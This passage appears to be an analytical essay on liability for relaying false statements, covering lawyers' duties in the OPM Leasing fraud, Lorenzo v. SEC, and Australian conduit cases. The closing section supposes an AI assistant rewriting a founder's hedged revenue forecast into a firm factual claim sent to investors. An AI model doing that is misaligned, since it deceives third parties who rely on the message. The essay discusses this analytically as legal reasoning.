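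*Must Lawyers Now Affirmatively Challenge Their Clients?* (Alonso, Cohen and Ross, 2020) explains that Model Rule 3.3 also requires a lawyer to correct a false statement of material fact that the lawyer has made to the court. A lawyer who learns that material evidence they offered is false must take reasonable steps to remedy it. These may include telling the court, even if the information would otherwise be confidential. The duty lasts until the proceeding ends. The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Truthfulness in statements to others* lists a recent opinion that applies this duty to false testimony by a witness who is not the client.

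Outside court, Rule 4.1 imposes no general duty to correct an honest mistake. If the lawyer learns about the early reopening only after sending the demand letter, they cannot repeat the six-week claim. They may also have to disclose the truth if silence would assist a fraud, but only where the confidentiality rule allows it. Staying silent while the landlord pays $120,000 because of the letter could well assist a fraud.

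One reason lawyers have a stricter duty in court is that a judge can force the landlord to pay, whereas the landlord can ignore a letter. The rules for mediation fit this explanation. A mediator helps the parties settle but cannot impose a result, and lawyers in mediation are subject to Rule 4.1 instead of Rule 3.3.

Judges also depend on the parties for their facts. In an ordinary lawsuit the landlord's lawyer can challenge the six-week claim, but sometimes a judge hears only one side, for example in an emergency application. Rule 3.3 then requires the lawyer to disclose all the material facts they know that the judge needs to make an informed decision, including those that hurt the client. This suggests that a lawyer should do more when nobody else can test the claim.

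That reasoning would also support stronger duties to some people outside court. The landlord's insurer can demand sales records, but a tenant who receives a lawyer's letter about unpaid rent may have no lawyer and not know what to ask for. California forbids a lawyer to suggest to an unrepresented person that the lawyer is disinterested, and restricts the legal advice the lawyer may give that person. It does not require the lawyer to check the client's claims more carefully before writing to someone unrepresented. An unrepresented tenant therefore gets less protection from a false claim than a judge does, despite being less able to detect it.

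### Whether lawyers gain by not asking

Defenders of the knowledge standard emphasize the client's need for help. The ABA says that clients "are generally entitled to be believed rather than doubted", and notes that investigations can be slow and expensive. If the restaurant's lawyer had to prove the closure before writing a letter, an owner with a true claim and poor records might struggle to get one sent. Clients who expected their own lawyer to investigate them might also tell the lawyer less, and would then get worse advice.

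Confidentiality further weakens the case for inquiry, because a lawyer who asks and finds a problem often can't tell the outsider about it. But the lawyer can stop repeating the claim. Kiernan, in *In Praise of Telling the Truth*, accepts that lawyers must sometimes withhold facts an opponent would want, but says that privilege never excuses a false statement.

Critics reply that a rule against known lies gives lawyers a reason not to check what their clients tell them. A lawyer who never asks for the sales records can demand $120,000 for lost profit, while one who sees them can claim only $80,000. The second lawyer has done better work, but the owner may prefer the first next time. The doctrine of wilful blindness applies only if the first lawyer already had strong reasons for suspicion.

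Criminal defence is the clearest example of lawyers avoiding a question. Alonso and colleagues quote a legal ethics textbook on defence lawyers who do not ask clients whether they committed the crime. A lawyer whose client has admitted a robbery could not let the client testify to having been somewhere else. There is a good argument for letting defence lawyers avoid the question, because the state has to prove guilt and the defendant may lose their liberty. That argument does not apply to a restaurant owner who is asking for money.

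The ABA says that the duties of competence and diligence may require a lawyer to inquire even without a high probability of fraud. This is sound advice, since the landlord may obtain the sales records and stop believing anything else the owner says. But lawyers owe those duties mainly to their clients, and an owner who gets $120,000 for an $80,000 loss is unlikely to complain that her lawyer didn't inquire.

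A more modest duty would require lawyers to read what is already in the file and ask the client about contradictions, as accountants do when they compile accounts. Lawyers would not have to guarantee their clients' claims, but a lawyer who had the sales records and ignored them would breach the duty. A lawyer could still avoid it by never requesting the records. Rule 11 prevents this by requiring a reasonable inquiry whatever the file contains, but applying it to every letter would make even a simple demand more expensive for the client.

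## The law firm that resigned in silence: OPM Leasing

A lawyer who learns that a client has lied can stop repeating the lie, but outsiders may still be relying on letters the lawyer has already sent them. Singer, Hutner, Levine & Seeman, a New York law firm, faced this problem in 1980. Its largest client, O.P.M. Leasing Services (OPM), had used the firm's paperwork to borrow money on fraudulent leases. The firm worked for OPM for three more months, then resigned without telling the lenders or OPM's next lawyers why.

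### Loans on fraudulent leases

Mordecai Weissman founded OPM in 1970, and his boyhood friend Myron Goodman soon joined him as a partner. The company borrowed money to buy computers, leased them to large companies such as AT&T and General Motors, and pledged the leases as security for more loans. *The Client-Fraud Dilemma* (Krach, 1987) bases its account largely on the report of the trustee who took charge of OPM after its bankruptcy.

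OPM offered its customers such generous terms that it never made money, and it stayed in business by pledging the same computers to several lenders. When its finances worsened in 1979, it began forging signatures and falsifying documents on a large scale to inflate the value of its computers and leases. Most of this fraud involved leases with the manufacturer Rockwell International. By the time OPM collapsed in early 1981, it had borrowed more than $196 million on fraudulent leases.

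Singer Hutner had represented OPM since 1971. The firm prepared the loan documents and wrote opinion letters, which give a lender the lawyers' legal conclusions about a deal, for example that the contracts are enforceable. Many banks relied on these letters when they lent to OPM. OPM provided over 60% of the firm's revenue and paid it about $7.9 million in total, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In re O.P.M. Leasing Services, Inc*. Andrew Reinhard, one of the firm's lawyers, was also a director of OPM.

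### The warnings

By early 1979 some of the firm's lawyers knew that Weissman and Goodman had engaged in lease fraud and bribery. The firm also knew that Goodman had recently run a $5 million cheque-kiting scheme, writing cheques between bank accounts to draw on money that wasn't there, and that OPM was very short of cash, which gave the company a motive for more fraud. The firm apparently did nothing about this. The trustee could not determine what Reinhard knew, but believed he was at least "a reluctant but knowing participant".

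On 12 June 1980 Goodman told the firm that he had carried out "wrongful transactions" for OPM in the past. The same day, a letter arrived from OPM's chief in-house accountant revealing the lease fraud, but nobody at the firm read it. The lawyers said Goodman had seized it unopened, but Goodman said he and Reinhard had made up that story. Goodman refused to return the letter or explain further unless the firm promised him complete confidentiality. The firm refused because it also represented Weissman and OPM.

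The firm then met the accountant and the accountant's lawyer. It learned that OPM had committed a fraud worth many millions of dollars and that some of the firm's own opinion letters relied on false documents. The accountant also believed that OPM could not survive without further fraud.

### Asking OPM to certify itself

Singer Hutner took advice from Joseph McLaughlin, a dean at Fordham Law School, and Henry Putzel, who had taught legal ethics there. They said the firm could keep OPM as a client if Goodman assured it that all wrongdoing had stopped. They regarded the fraudulent leases as a completed fraud, which the firm had neither a duty nor a right to disclose. To prevent more fraud, they recommended steps such as having OPM certify in writing that each new deal was legitimate.

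The certificates proved false. After June 1980 OPM borrowed another $70 million on fraudulent leases. The trustee accepted that the two advisers had acted in good faith, but called their advice "the worst possible" for everyone involved, including the lenders. Putzel maintained that the advice was correct given what they knew at the time.

Asking the client is usually a sensible first step, because an honest client will correct a mistake. But Goodman had already admitted to wrongdoing, and a company that forges leases will also sign a certificate saying they are genuine. The certificates might have helped the firm show that OPM had deceived it, but they did nothing to protect the banks. Similarly, if an AI assistant notices the founder's conflicting revenue figures and only asks "Are you sure?", it does not protect anyone relying on them if the founder is lying.

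Rockwell was a better source because it had no reason to lie about its own leases. In June and July, Singer Hutner's lawyers twice noticed oddities in the title documents for Rockwell deals, and the trustee thought they should have tried to confirm the documents with third parties. Checking might not have worked, because Goodman had chosen Rockwell partly for internal procedures that made the fraud hard to discover.

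The ABA's 2020 opinion on the duty to inquire covers this situation. As Alonso and colleagues summarise it, a lawyer who needs information from someone other than the client should get it if possible without revealing confidences. Otherwise, the lawyer must ask the client's permission. If the client refuses, the lawyer must decline the work or withdraw. The New York State Bar Association describes a city bar opinion that applies something closer to a negligence standard. Under that opinion, a lawyer who helps with a suspicious deal is not acting competently if serious doubts would have led a reasonable lawyer to investigate or stay out.

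### Leaving without a warning

In September 1980 Goodman admitted to a multi-million-dollar fraud but denied that it had continued after June. Singer Hutner voted to resign and completed its withdrawal in December. As its advisers recommended, the firm tried to leave without harming OPM. It told anyone who asked that it and OPM had agreed to part ways. Putzel told one of the firm's partners not to warn even a close friend about OPM. OPM's next law firm, which knew nothing of the fraud, closed six more fraudulent financings, worth over $15 million.

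Singer Hutner's explanation was misleading, because the firm had decided to leave after learning of a fraud. Refusing to give any reason would have been more honest and might have made the new lawyers more cautious. Leaving in June would have kept the firm out of the summer's fraudulent loans. But if it had left just as quietly, OPM could have hired another firm three months sooner and borrowed the money anyway.

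OPM filed for bankruptcy on 11 March 1981. Goodman and Weissman pleaded guilty to defrauding lenders of more than $210 million and went to prison for 12 and 10 years, according to The New York Times Magazine's *Ethics and The Law*. Singer Hutner became a defendant in several multi-million-dollar lawsuits.

Even after the bankruptcy, the firm told the trustee that it had to keep its former clients' secrets until a court decided otherwise. The bankruptcy judge sided with the trustee in *Matter of OPM Leasing Services, Inc* (Lifland, 1981). A company's lawyer-client privilege belongs to the company, and the trustee had taken over the power to waive it, so Goodman could not keep OPM's communications with its lawyers secret. Similarly, the accountants in the 1136 Tenants case owed their warning to the housing cooperative, not to the agent who ran it.

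### When a lawyer must withdraw

Under the ABA's Model Rule 1.2(d), a lawyer may not help a client with conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. Rule 1.16 requires a lawyer to withdraw if continuing would break the ethics rules or other law. It allows a lawyer to withdraw if the client persists in conduct involving the lawyer's services that the lawyer reasonably believes is criminal or fraudulent, or if the client has already used those services for a crime or fraud. Rule 1.16 would have allowed Singer Hutner to leave in June 1980, because it knew by then that OPM had used the firm's opinion letters in a fraud. Whether it had to leave would have depended on whether it knew, or had deliberately avoided knowing, that the new deals were fraudulent too.

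The ABA's 2023 amendment added the duty to inquire. It also requires lawyers to withdraw if a client still seeks to use their services for a crime or fraud, or keeps using them for one, after the lawyers have explained why they cannot help. Under the amended rule, Singer Hutner would have had to reconsider whether to keep representing OPM when its lawyers noticed the odd title documents.

Rule 1.16 also requires departing lawyers to take reasonable steps to protect the client's interests, such as giving the client time to hire someone else. Such protection is plainly right for an honest client, but it gave OPM time to find a new law firm to close its fraudulent loans.

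### Taking back an opinion letter

In a noisy withdrawal, the lawyer warns outsiders not to rely on an earlier document, but does not have to say what the client did.

The ABA recognises in its comments to Rules 1.2 and 4.1 that withdrawing may not be enough to avoid assisting a client's fraud. In its version of the Rule 4.1 comment, the Nebraska Judicial Branch says that withdrawing is ordinarily enough, but that a lawyer may sometimes need to give notice of the withdrawal and "disaffirm an opinion, document, affirmation or the like".

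The idea came out of a dispute over confidentiality. In February 1983 the ABA's House of Delegates rejected a draft of Rule 1.6 that would have let lawyers reveal client fraud to prevent or repair serious financial harm. The rejection left many people dissatisfied. *Rule 1.6 and the Noisy Withdrawal*, a law journal article, describes the political compromise that followed in August. The delegates kept the strict rule, but a comment to it said that lawyers could still announce their withdrawal and disown documents.

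The ABA's ethics committee applied the idea in Formal Opinion 92-366. *‘Noisy Withdrawal’ from Client’s Fraud* (Daly, 2000) describes the facts. A small company wants a bank loan, and its lawyer writes to the bank that the company's customer contracts are enforceable. The lawyer later discovers that someone had fraudulently altered some of the contracts before the lawyer saw them. The client admits it but refuses to tell the bank.

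The committee's answer depended on whether the fraud was over. If the client is still using the letter to deceive the bank, or the lawyer reasonably believes that it will do so, the lawyer may disown the letter. If the fraud is complete and the lawyer has no reason to expect more, the lawyer may resign but may not disown anything. Some members dissented vigorously. The distinction is hard to apply because lawyers often have to rely on the client to say whether the fraud has ended. Goodman said that the fraud had ended, but his accountant had good reason to think otherwise.

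An express New York rule avoids part of this difficulty. It lets a lawyer withdraw an opinion that "was based on materially inaccurate information" if an outsider still relies on it, even if the fraud is over. New York kept this rule when it replaced its ethics code in 2009.

In 2000 Daly found no reported court case applying the New York rule and very few accounts of lawyers using it. One difficulty is that asking the bank whether it still relies on the letter may alert it. A lawyer who suspects fraud but cannot prove it also risks a lawsuit from the client. But Daly points out that lawyers may have used the rule successfully in private, where no court case would record it, by threatening to withdraw an opinion unless the client put things right.

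Krach doubts that outsiders would understand a noisy withdrawal. If a law firm also represents the agency that regulates its client, for example, people may think it resigned because of a conflict of interest. And if outsiders came to treat every such notice as a sign of fraud, an honest client whose lawyer left after a personal quarrel might struggle to find a new one.

A notice disowning dozens of opinion letters would have been hard to mistake for a sign of a mere quarrel between OPM and its lawyers. But it would have gone to the lenders who held those letters, and not necessarily to new lenders or OPM's next law firm.

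### Revealing the fraud itself

In 2003 the ABA adopted exceptions to confidentiality much like those it had rejected twenty years earlier. Rule 1.6(b)(2) lets a lawyer reveal confidential information to prevent a crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause substantial financial injury. Rule 1.6(b)(3) lets a lawyer reveal what is necessary to "prevent, mitigate or rectify" such injury, whether it has already happened or is reasonably certain to happen. Both exceptions apply only if the client has used the lawyer's services in the crime or fraud.

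Under these exceptions, Singer Hutner could have told the banks in June 1980 about the fraudulent leases, whether or not the fraud had ended. It could also have warned the next law firm, if that was reasonably necessary to prevent more losses.

Rule 1.6 only permits disclosure, but Rule 4.1(b) can make it a duty by forbidding silence that would assist a client's fraud, unless Rule 1.6 prohibits disclosure. A lawyer whose silence would assist a fraud must therefore speak if the state's confidentiality rule permits disclosure and stay silent if it doesn't. The duty to speak should seldom arise even in the more permissive states, because a lawyer can usually avoid assisting a fraud by resigning and disowning any earlier documents.

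States have never agreed on Rule 1.6. By early 1987 seventeen had adopted some version of the Model Rules, but only Delaware, Missouri and Montana had taken the 1983 confidentiality rule without significant changes, according to Krach. Maryland adopted the draft that the ABA had rejected. A later count, published by Marquette University Law School, divides the jurisdictions by what a lawyer may do about a client's fraud:

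| | Must disclose | May disclose | May not disclose | Must resign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fraud | 4 | 40 | 7 | 0 |
| Other fraud | 2 | 24 | 23 | 2 |

Wisconsin and New Jersey were the two states that required lawyers to disclose even non-criminal fraud. Some states may have changed their rules since. Lawyers who work in several states have to work out which state's rule applies before they can warn anyone.

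### Reporting to the company's board

Under Model Rule 1.13, a company's lawyer who knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must normally refer the matter to a higher authority in the company, if necessary the board. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, the lawyer may reveal confidential information to prevent substantial injury to the company. This rule does not permit disclosure to prevent harm only to the company's lenders.

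After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress ordered the SEC to set standards for lawyers who represent companies with public investors. The SEC's rules, known as Part 205, took effect in August 2003. A lawyer who learns of evidence of a material violation of securities law or a similar breach must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.

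The duty applies when it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers After Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cramton, Cohen and Koniak, 2004) calls this a "troublesome double-negative standard". The standard at least covers lawyers who ignore strong evidence, whatever they say they believed.

The SEC originally proposed making noisy withdrawal compulsory. If the company did not respond properly and a serious violation was continuing or about to happen, an outside lawyer would have had to resign, tell the SEC that the resignation was for "professional considerations", and disown any false document the lawyer had helped to file. After lawyers objected, the SEC suggested that the company could report the resignation instead. It never adopted either version. Part 205 allows, but does not require, a lawyer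 to reveal confidential information to the SEC to prevent or repair serious financial harm from a violation.

Part 205 would not have applied to OPM, which was a private company. Reporting to the board would not have helped much either, since Weissman had committed fraud himself and Reinhard was one of Singer Hutner's own lawyers. A public company's independent directors have more reason to act. Even so, SEC commissioner Lee (2022) argued in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance* that regulators still lacked sufficient standards for assessing corporate lawyers' advice, although bad advice harms investors.

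### Confidentiality or disclosure

In *Lawyers' Duty of Confidentiality and Clients' Crimes and Frauds*, Richmond (2022) defends broad confidentiality because clients need to trust their lawyers and speak candidly. A client who fears exposure may hide a plan that the lawyer could have talked them out of. Goodman did stop talking when Singer Hutner refused to promise complete secrecy. But he had told the firm something, his lawyers had kept it secret from the lenders, and he carried on with the fraud. His case is poor evidence that lawyers who keep secrets can persuade clients to stop.

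Lawyers can also misjudge what they learn. Suppose a client believes a novel business plan is legal and the lawyer disagrees. If the lawyer had to report the plan, the client would have to give it up or risk prosecution, even if a court would have found it legal. A mistaken accusation of fraud could also ruin a company that depends on bank loans. These are good reasons to require strong evidence before a lawyer speaks.

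Critics of confidentiality reply that outsiders lend money because of documents the lawyer wrote. Krach reports that these critics distinguish lawyers who argue cases from lawyers who advise on deals. In court, an opponent can challenge what a lawyer says, and a judge decides. When OPM borrowed money, nobody filled either role, and the banks treated Singer Hutner's letters as a reason to lend.

Clients who plan fraud also have limited protection to lose. Courts have long refused to apply the lawyer-client privilege when a client used a lawyer to further a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer knew nothing about it. Lawyers may also reveal confidences to defend themselves. Under the rule the ABA adopted in 1983, a firm in Singer Hutner's position could have revealed Goodman's secrets when the banks sued it, but not to stop the banks from lending.

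Neither side has much evidence about how clients behave. Krach presents the debate almost entirely as argument, although differences between states' rules offer a way to test the claims. If permission to disclose made clients much less candid, lawyers in states that allow disclosure should be worse informed than those in states that forbid it.

Krach notes that a law firm may avoid disclosing fraud because it depends on the client's fees. It may instead accept the client's promise to stop, or avoid learning more. Singer Hutner had a strong incentive to believe Goodman. A rule that only permits disclosure leaves the decision to a firm in that position, which is a reason to require firms at least to withdraw false opinion letters. The firm could correct its own statement to the bank without revealing everything the client had told it.

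## Bankers and estate agents who forward a client's statements

People accused of passing on a falsehood often reply that someone else wrote it. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence from a banker who had forwarded false emails for his boss, but Australia's highest court accepted it from an estate agent and a search engine. Much of the difference is explained by the banker knowing the truth, though the judges also considered whose claim the statement appeared to be.

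### Ten million dollars of "confirmed assets"

Francis Lorenzo ran investment banking at Charles Vista, a small New York brokerage. His only banking client was Waste2Energy, a start-up that claimed to have new technology for turning waste into electricity. According to the legal archive Oyez, the company tried to avoid financial ruin in 2009 by selling up to $15 million of debentures, a form of debt not secured by any particular asset.

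The company had valued its intangible assets, chiefly the technology, at over $10 million. Lorenzo doubted this figure and later admitted that he had known the technology did not really work, according to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Affirms Lorenzo v. SEC, Expanding the Scope of Primary Liability*. After an audit, the company wrote off the intangible assets completely. In early October, Lorenzo learned that the company's total assets were $370,552, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019). Later that month, he told prospective investors by email that the company had $10 million in "confirmed assets", about 27 times the true total.

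Lorenzo's boss had supplied the main content, approved the emails and told him to send them. Lorenzo signed them with his own name and title and invited the investors to call him with questions. The SEC fined him $15,000 and barred him from the securities industry for life.

### Why Lorenzo did not "make" the statements

The SEC's main rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, has three parts. Part (a) forbids schemes to defraud, part (b) forbids making an untrue statement of a material fact, and part (c) forbids acts that operate as a fraud.

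The Supreme Court had narrowed part (b) in Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders (2011). Shareholders of Janus Capital Group sued the group and its investment-advice subsidiary over false statements in the prospectuses of mutual funds that the subsidiary advised. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the maker of a statement is the person with "ultimate authority" over its content and whether and how to communicate it. *Supreme Court Limits the Meaning of "Making" a Statement Under Rule 10b-5* (2011), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the test excludes anyone who prepares or publishes a statement on behalf of another. The subsidiary had helped to write the prospectuses, but under that test the funds had made the statements. Mondaq's *Whether the Supreme Court's Decision in Janus Applies to Government* (2014) compares the distinction to that between a speaker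 and a speechwriter.

The justices also called attribution strong evidence of who made a statement. Lorenzo's name was at the bottom of the emails, but the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that his boss had made the statements because the boss had controlled their content.

### Liable for sending them

The appeals court still held Lorenzo liable under parts (a) and (c), because he had knowingly sent false information to investors. The Supreme Court agreed, six to two, in March 2019. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that using false statements to sell securities is "a paradigmatic example of securities fraud", and saw no reason Congress or the SEC would have wanted to leave it out of the rule (quoted in SCOTUSblog).

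By then Lorenzo no longer disputed that he had intended to deceive, so the decision covers a messenger who knows the message is false. Breyer added that liability would typically be wrong for someone only distantly involved, such as a mailroom clerk. But Lorenzo had written directly to investors as a vice president of an investment bank and offered to answer their questions.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who had written the Janus opinion, dissented with Justice Neil Gorsuch. Thomas argued that Lorenzo had at most helped with someone else's scheme, because he "did not himself plan, scheme, design or strategize", and that the SEC could have charged him with aiding and abetting instead (Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds SEC on Scope of Securities Fraud Liability* (2019)). The distinction matters to investors, who can sue someone who commits securities fraud but not someone who only aids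 it.

Breyer answered well that nobody can aid a fraud unless someone else commits one. If the boss had honestly believed the $10 million figure and only Lorenzo had known better, Lorenzo would have escaped liability under Thomas's approach. Thomas had a stronger complaint, that the decision left little of Janus. Breyer replied that Janus still protects people who neither make nor spread a false statement. This is rather odd, because someone who drafts a lie for another person to deliver may have more protection than the person who delivers it.

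Brett Kavanaugh took no part in the Supreme Court's decision because he had already heard the case as an appeals judge. BrokeAndBroker's *Supreme Court Affirms DC Circuit on Lorenzo v. SEC* quotes his dissent there, which described Lorenzo's conduct as "in essence forwarding emails after being told to do so by your boss". Kavanaugh thought Lorenzo had hardly considered what the emails said, and pointed out that they mentioned the boss's request. If Lorenzo had hardly considered the contents, he was careless and not a fraudster. Mentioning the request would not have helped him much, because naming the source of a claim does not excuse a person who knows it is false. The appeals court did cancel Lorenzo's lifetime ban.

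### The Australian test for a conduit

Someone who honestly passes on a false statement needs no special defence under Rule 10b-5, because the rule requires an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. In Australia, by contrast, section 52 of the Trade Practices Act 1974 forbade companies to engage in misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, and a company could breach it while acting honestly and reasonably. The same prohibition now appears in section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law. Applied literally, it could make a company liable for every false statement it innocently repeated.

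The High Court of Australia suggested a limit in Yorke v Lucas (1985). The buyers of a business had sued the company that acted as the seller's agent, along with its managing director, over false turnover figures. The court held that the director was not personally liable because he did not know the figures were wrong. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' summary, *Yorke v Lucas* (1985), a person is liable for involvement in a company's breach only if they know the essential facts that make it a breach, but they need not know that those facts break the law.

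The judges then considered companies that pass on information. They "very much doubt[ed]" that a company misleads anyone if the circumstances make it apparent that the information comes from someone else and that the company disclaims any belief in its truth or falsity, "merely passing it on for what ...". The remark was cautious, and it did not help the agent in that case, which the trial judge had already held liable for an unwitting breach. But later courts treated it as the test for whether a company is a conduit. A New Zealand judge, Robin Cooke, restated it as a rule for "an innocent agent who acts merely as a conduit".

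### The boundary through the swimming pool

The High Court of Australia applied the test to an estate agent's brochure in *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty Pty Limited* (2004). In February 1997 Jeffrey Butcher and Judith Radford, who ran a carpet-cleaning business, were looking for a property near Sydney to redevelop and resell. A local agency, Lachlan Elder Realty, gave them a brochure for a waterfront house. The back of the brochure had a survey diagram that the agency had copied from the seller's draft contract. The diagram showed the mean high water mark, which everyone took to be the boundary, on the far side of the swimming pool.

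The couple wanted to move the pool to make room for entertaining. An architectural designer and a builder relied on the diagram and told them it could be done. They bought the house at auction for $1.36 million and then learned from a new survey that the boundary ran through the pool. The trial judge found that they would not have bid if they had known, and ordered the seller to return their $200,000 deposit with interest. The couple also sued the agency for their losses.

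The buyers lost in the High Court by three votes to two. The majority held that the agency had communicated the seller's claim "without adopting it or endorsing it". The agency was a small suburban firm that did not claim any skill in surveying, and the diagram was plainly a surveyor's work. The buyers were shrewd, were making a large investment and had professional advisers. Each side of the sheet also carried a notice that the information came from sources believed to be reliable, that its accuracy could not be guaranteed and that readers should make their own enquiries.

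There was no evidence that either buyer had seen these notices. The majority asked instead what a reasonable person in the buyers' position would have understood. They thought such a person would have read all of a short document after having it for twelve days. The judges accepted that a different approach might suit inexperienced people who had to decide quickly without advice.

Justice Michael McHugh, dissenting, looked at everything the agency had done to sell the house. It had chosen to put the diagram in its own marketing, and the copy left out the surveyor's name. Lachlan Elder, who ran the agency, had discussed with Butcher the plan to move the pool and was sceptical, but he did nothing to correct the buyers' mistake about the boundary. McHugh also pointed out that an agency that calls its sources reliable has not disclaimed belief in what they say.

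Justice Michael Kirby objected mainly to the size of the print. He reproduced the notices in his judgment at their original size, beside the agency's slogan, "nobody does it better". He wrote that it took "a large measure of judicial self-deception" to say the buyers should have read them, and predicted that companies would put tiny disclaimers on everything.

McHugh's last point is difficult to answer on the wording of the Yorke test, which requires the relayer to disclaim any belief. But Elder did not know that the diagram was wrong, and it is hard to expect an estate agent to find an error that a designer, a builder and a solicitor had missed before the auction. Kirby's complaint concerns a separate problem. A notice that nobody reads may be a fair way to decide who pays afterwards, but it does not warn anyone. Shareholders in the 1136 Tenants case similarly missed the accountants' disclaimers.

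### Google's sponsored links

Nine years later the High Court considered a case in which Google had passed on advertisers' statements largely automatically. Between 2005 and 2008, people who searched Google for one business sometimes saw an advertisement with that business's name as its headline and a link to a competitor. A search for "harvey world travel", for instance, produced an advertisement headed "Harvey Travel" that linked to STA Travel's website. The consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), argued that Google had misled its users.

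Google's software let advertisers choose an option called keyword insertion, which used the words a user had typed as the headline. An appeals court held that Google had therefore created the message itself, and was unlike a newspaper or the owner of a billboard.

In *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013), all five judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed with that result. Three of them reasoned that the advertiser had determined every relevant part of the advertisement: its text, its link, the keywords that triggered it and the use of keyword insertion. Google's technology "merely assembles information provided by others". The advertisements appeared under the heading "Sponsored Links" and showed the advertiser's web address, so ordinary users would have understood that Google was not endorsing them.

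Google's staff came closer than its software to making the company liable. In March 2006 an employee recommended that the car-sales site Carsales adopt keywords from a sister company's account, sent the site a list that included "Honda .com.au", and then added that keyword to its account. Another employee later highlighted it as one of the site's best performers. The three judges considered this relevant, but held that the evidence "never rose so high as to prove" that Google's staff had chosen the keywords or created the advertisements. This implies that a relayer who picks the misleading words could lose its protection.

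Justice Kenneth Hayne agreed that Google should win, but only because of how the ACCC had argued its case. He rejected any general rule that publishers are liable only for advertisements they endorse. Parliament had given publishers a separate defence if they received an advertisement in the ordinary course of business and had no reason to suspect a breach. Hayne thought this showed that publishing an advertisement could itself be a breach. The other three replied that the defence could still help a publisher who endorsed an advertisement without realising it was misleading. The disagreement matters for automated services because the trial judge had found that Google would not have qualified for the defence.

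The ACCC did not accuse Google of knowingly helping the advertisers, an accusation that would have raised the question of what the company knew. One dog trainer complained to Google that a competitor was using his business's name. Google told him to take it up with the competitor, whose agency removed the keywords a month later. The judges cited this as an example of how hard it is for Google to tell, before anyone complains, whether a business named in a headline is the advertiser's competitor or its partner.

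### How a relayer comes to adopt a claim

Australian courts have refused to treat several other relayers as conduits, usually because of how they presented the claim. One was a wholesaler that sold children's sleepwear with inaccurate safety labels. Nothing on the labels showed who had written them, so the judge held that the wholesaler had adopted their contents. To be treated as a conduit, a relayer therefore has to show readers that the claim comes from someone else.

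Claiming expertise can have the same effect. John G Glass, a Sydney estate agency, marketed a building as having 180 square metres of space to let when it had only 137.4. The higher figure came from the seller's consultant, and the agency's brochure had a longer disclaimer than the one in Butcher. But the agency advertised itself as a consultant to institutional investors, and the court held that buyers would not expect such a firm to pass on figures without vouching for them. An estate agent might also be able to measure floor area, whereas few could survey a boundary.

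A disclaimer can make matters worse. In Mackman v Stengold (1991), a company selling franchises gave buyers a report with profit forecasts that its accountants appeared to have prepared. The accountants had accepted the company's figures, and stated that they had not audited them and gave no warranty of accuracy. The judge found this notice misleading in itself, because readers would infer from it that the accountants had done more than copy the figures. The accountants could have avoided suggesting that they had done something short of an audit by stating that the company supplied the figures and they copied them.

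An agent who claims to have only passed on information also needs evidence of that. In a later case summarised by the law firm Moray & Agnew, the estate agency McGrath advertised a home with a diagram of cars parked on a shared driveway, which implied that the buyer would have the space to themselves. McGrath argued that it was only a conduit for the information. The judge found no evidence that the information had come from anyone else, and thought the disclaimer would not have led a reasonable reader to doubt what the diagram implied.

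Lorenzo would have struggled to show that he was only a conduit under Australian law, even if he had not known the figure was false. He wrote as a banker about a company's finances, which was his field. He used the word "confirmed", offered to take questions and included nothing to suggest he did not believe the figure.

### Fairness opinions and investment research

Two professional rules deal with the same problem before anyone sues. The first comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerages. When one company buys another, a board often asks an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter saying that the price is fair to shareholders from a financial point of view. The bank usually relies on forecasts from its client's managers, who may want the deal to go through.

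FINRA Rule 5150 applies to a bank's fairness opinion if the bank knows, or has reason to know, that the client will give the opinion to its public shareholders or describe it to them. The bank must then disclose whether it independently verified the client information that formed a substantial basis for the opinion and, if so, which information. It must also disclose any fee that depends on the deal's completion. The rule does not require verification, so a bank that checked nothing can comply by saying so.

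The disclosure under Rule 5150 is a better disclaimer than the one in Butcher, because shareholders learn from it what the bank did. The agency's statement in Butcher, "We cannot guarantee its accuracy", would be true whether the agency had spent a week checking the diagram or never looked at it. But banks routinely write that they relied on the client's information without verifying it, and shareholders may pay little attention to a sentence they see so often.

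The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, puts more responsibility on the person who passes on a claim. Its Standard I(C) forbids members from knowingly making misrepresentations in their professional work, and the institute's guidance extends "knowingly" to what a member should have known. The guidance also tells members to take care with outside material, such as credit ratings, research and marketing documents, because they are responsible for errors in it that affect their own business.

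The same standard forbids plagiarism, so an analyst who uses someone else's research must normally name the source. But naming the source is not enough. An analyst who recommended Waste2Energy's debentures and wrote "according to the company, it has $10 million of assets" would have credited the right source but should also have noticed the company's public write-off. Like the law of negligent misrepresentation that applied to Theodore Proud, the standard requires care from people whose business is to inform investors.

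### An assistant that strengthens the claim

None of these judges considered software that rewrites a user's claim, so whether an AI assistant can be a conduit is an open question that has to be argued from the reasons they gave.

In the easy case, an assistant sends the founder's own sentence, "Our recurring revenue is $2.4 million", from the founder's account. The founder chose the content, as Google's advertisers did, and the investors can see whose claim it is. Correcting the spelling would not change either fact. If the assistant has no sign that the figure is wrong, it has a good claim to be treated as a conduit.

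Suppose the founder types "about 2.4 if the renewals come in", and the assistant writes "We have reached $2.4 million in recurring revenue." The assistant has turned a conditional forecast into a statement of fact. Google won because the advertisers had determined every relevant part of their advertisements, but here the assistant chose the misleading words. It has also done more than the estate agent, which copied the survey's boundary line accurately. On this reasoning, the assistant is not a conduit for the stronger claim, although it may still be one for the rest of the email.

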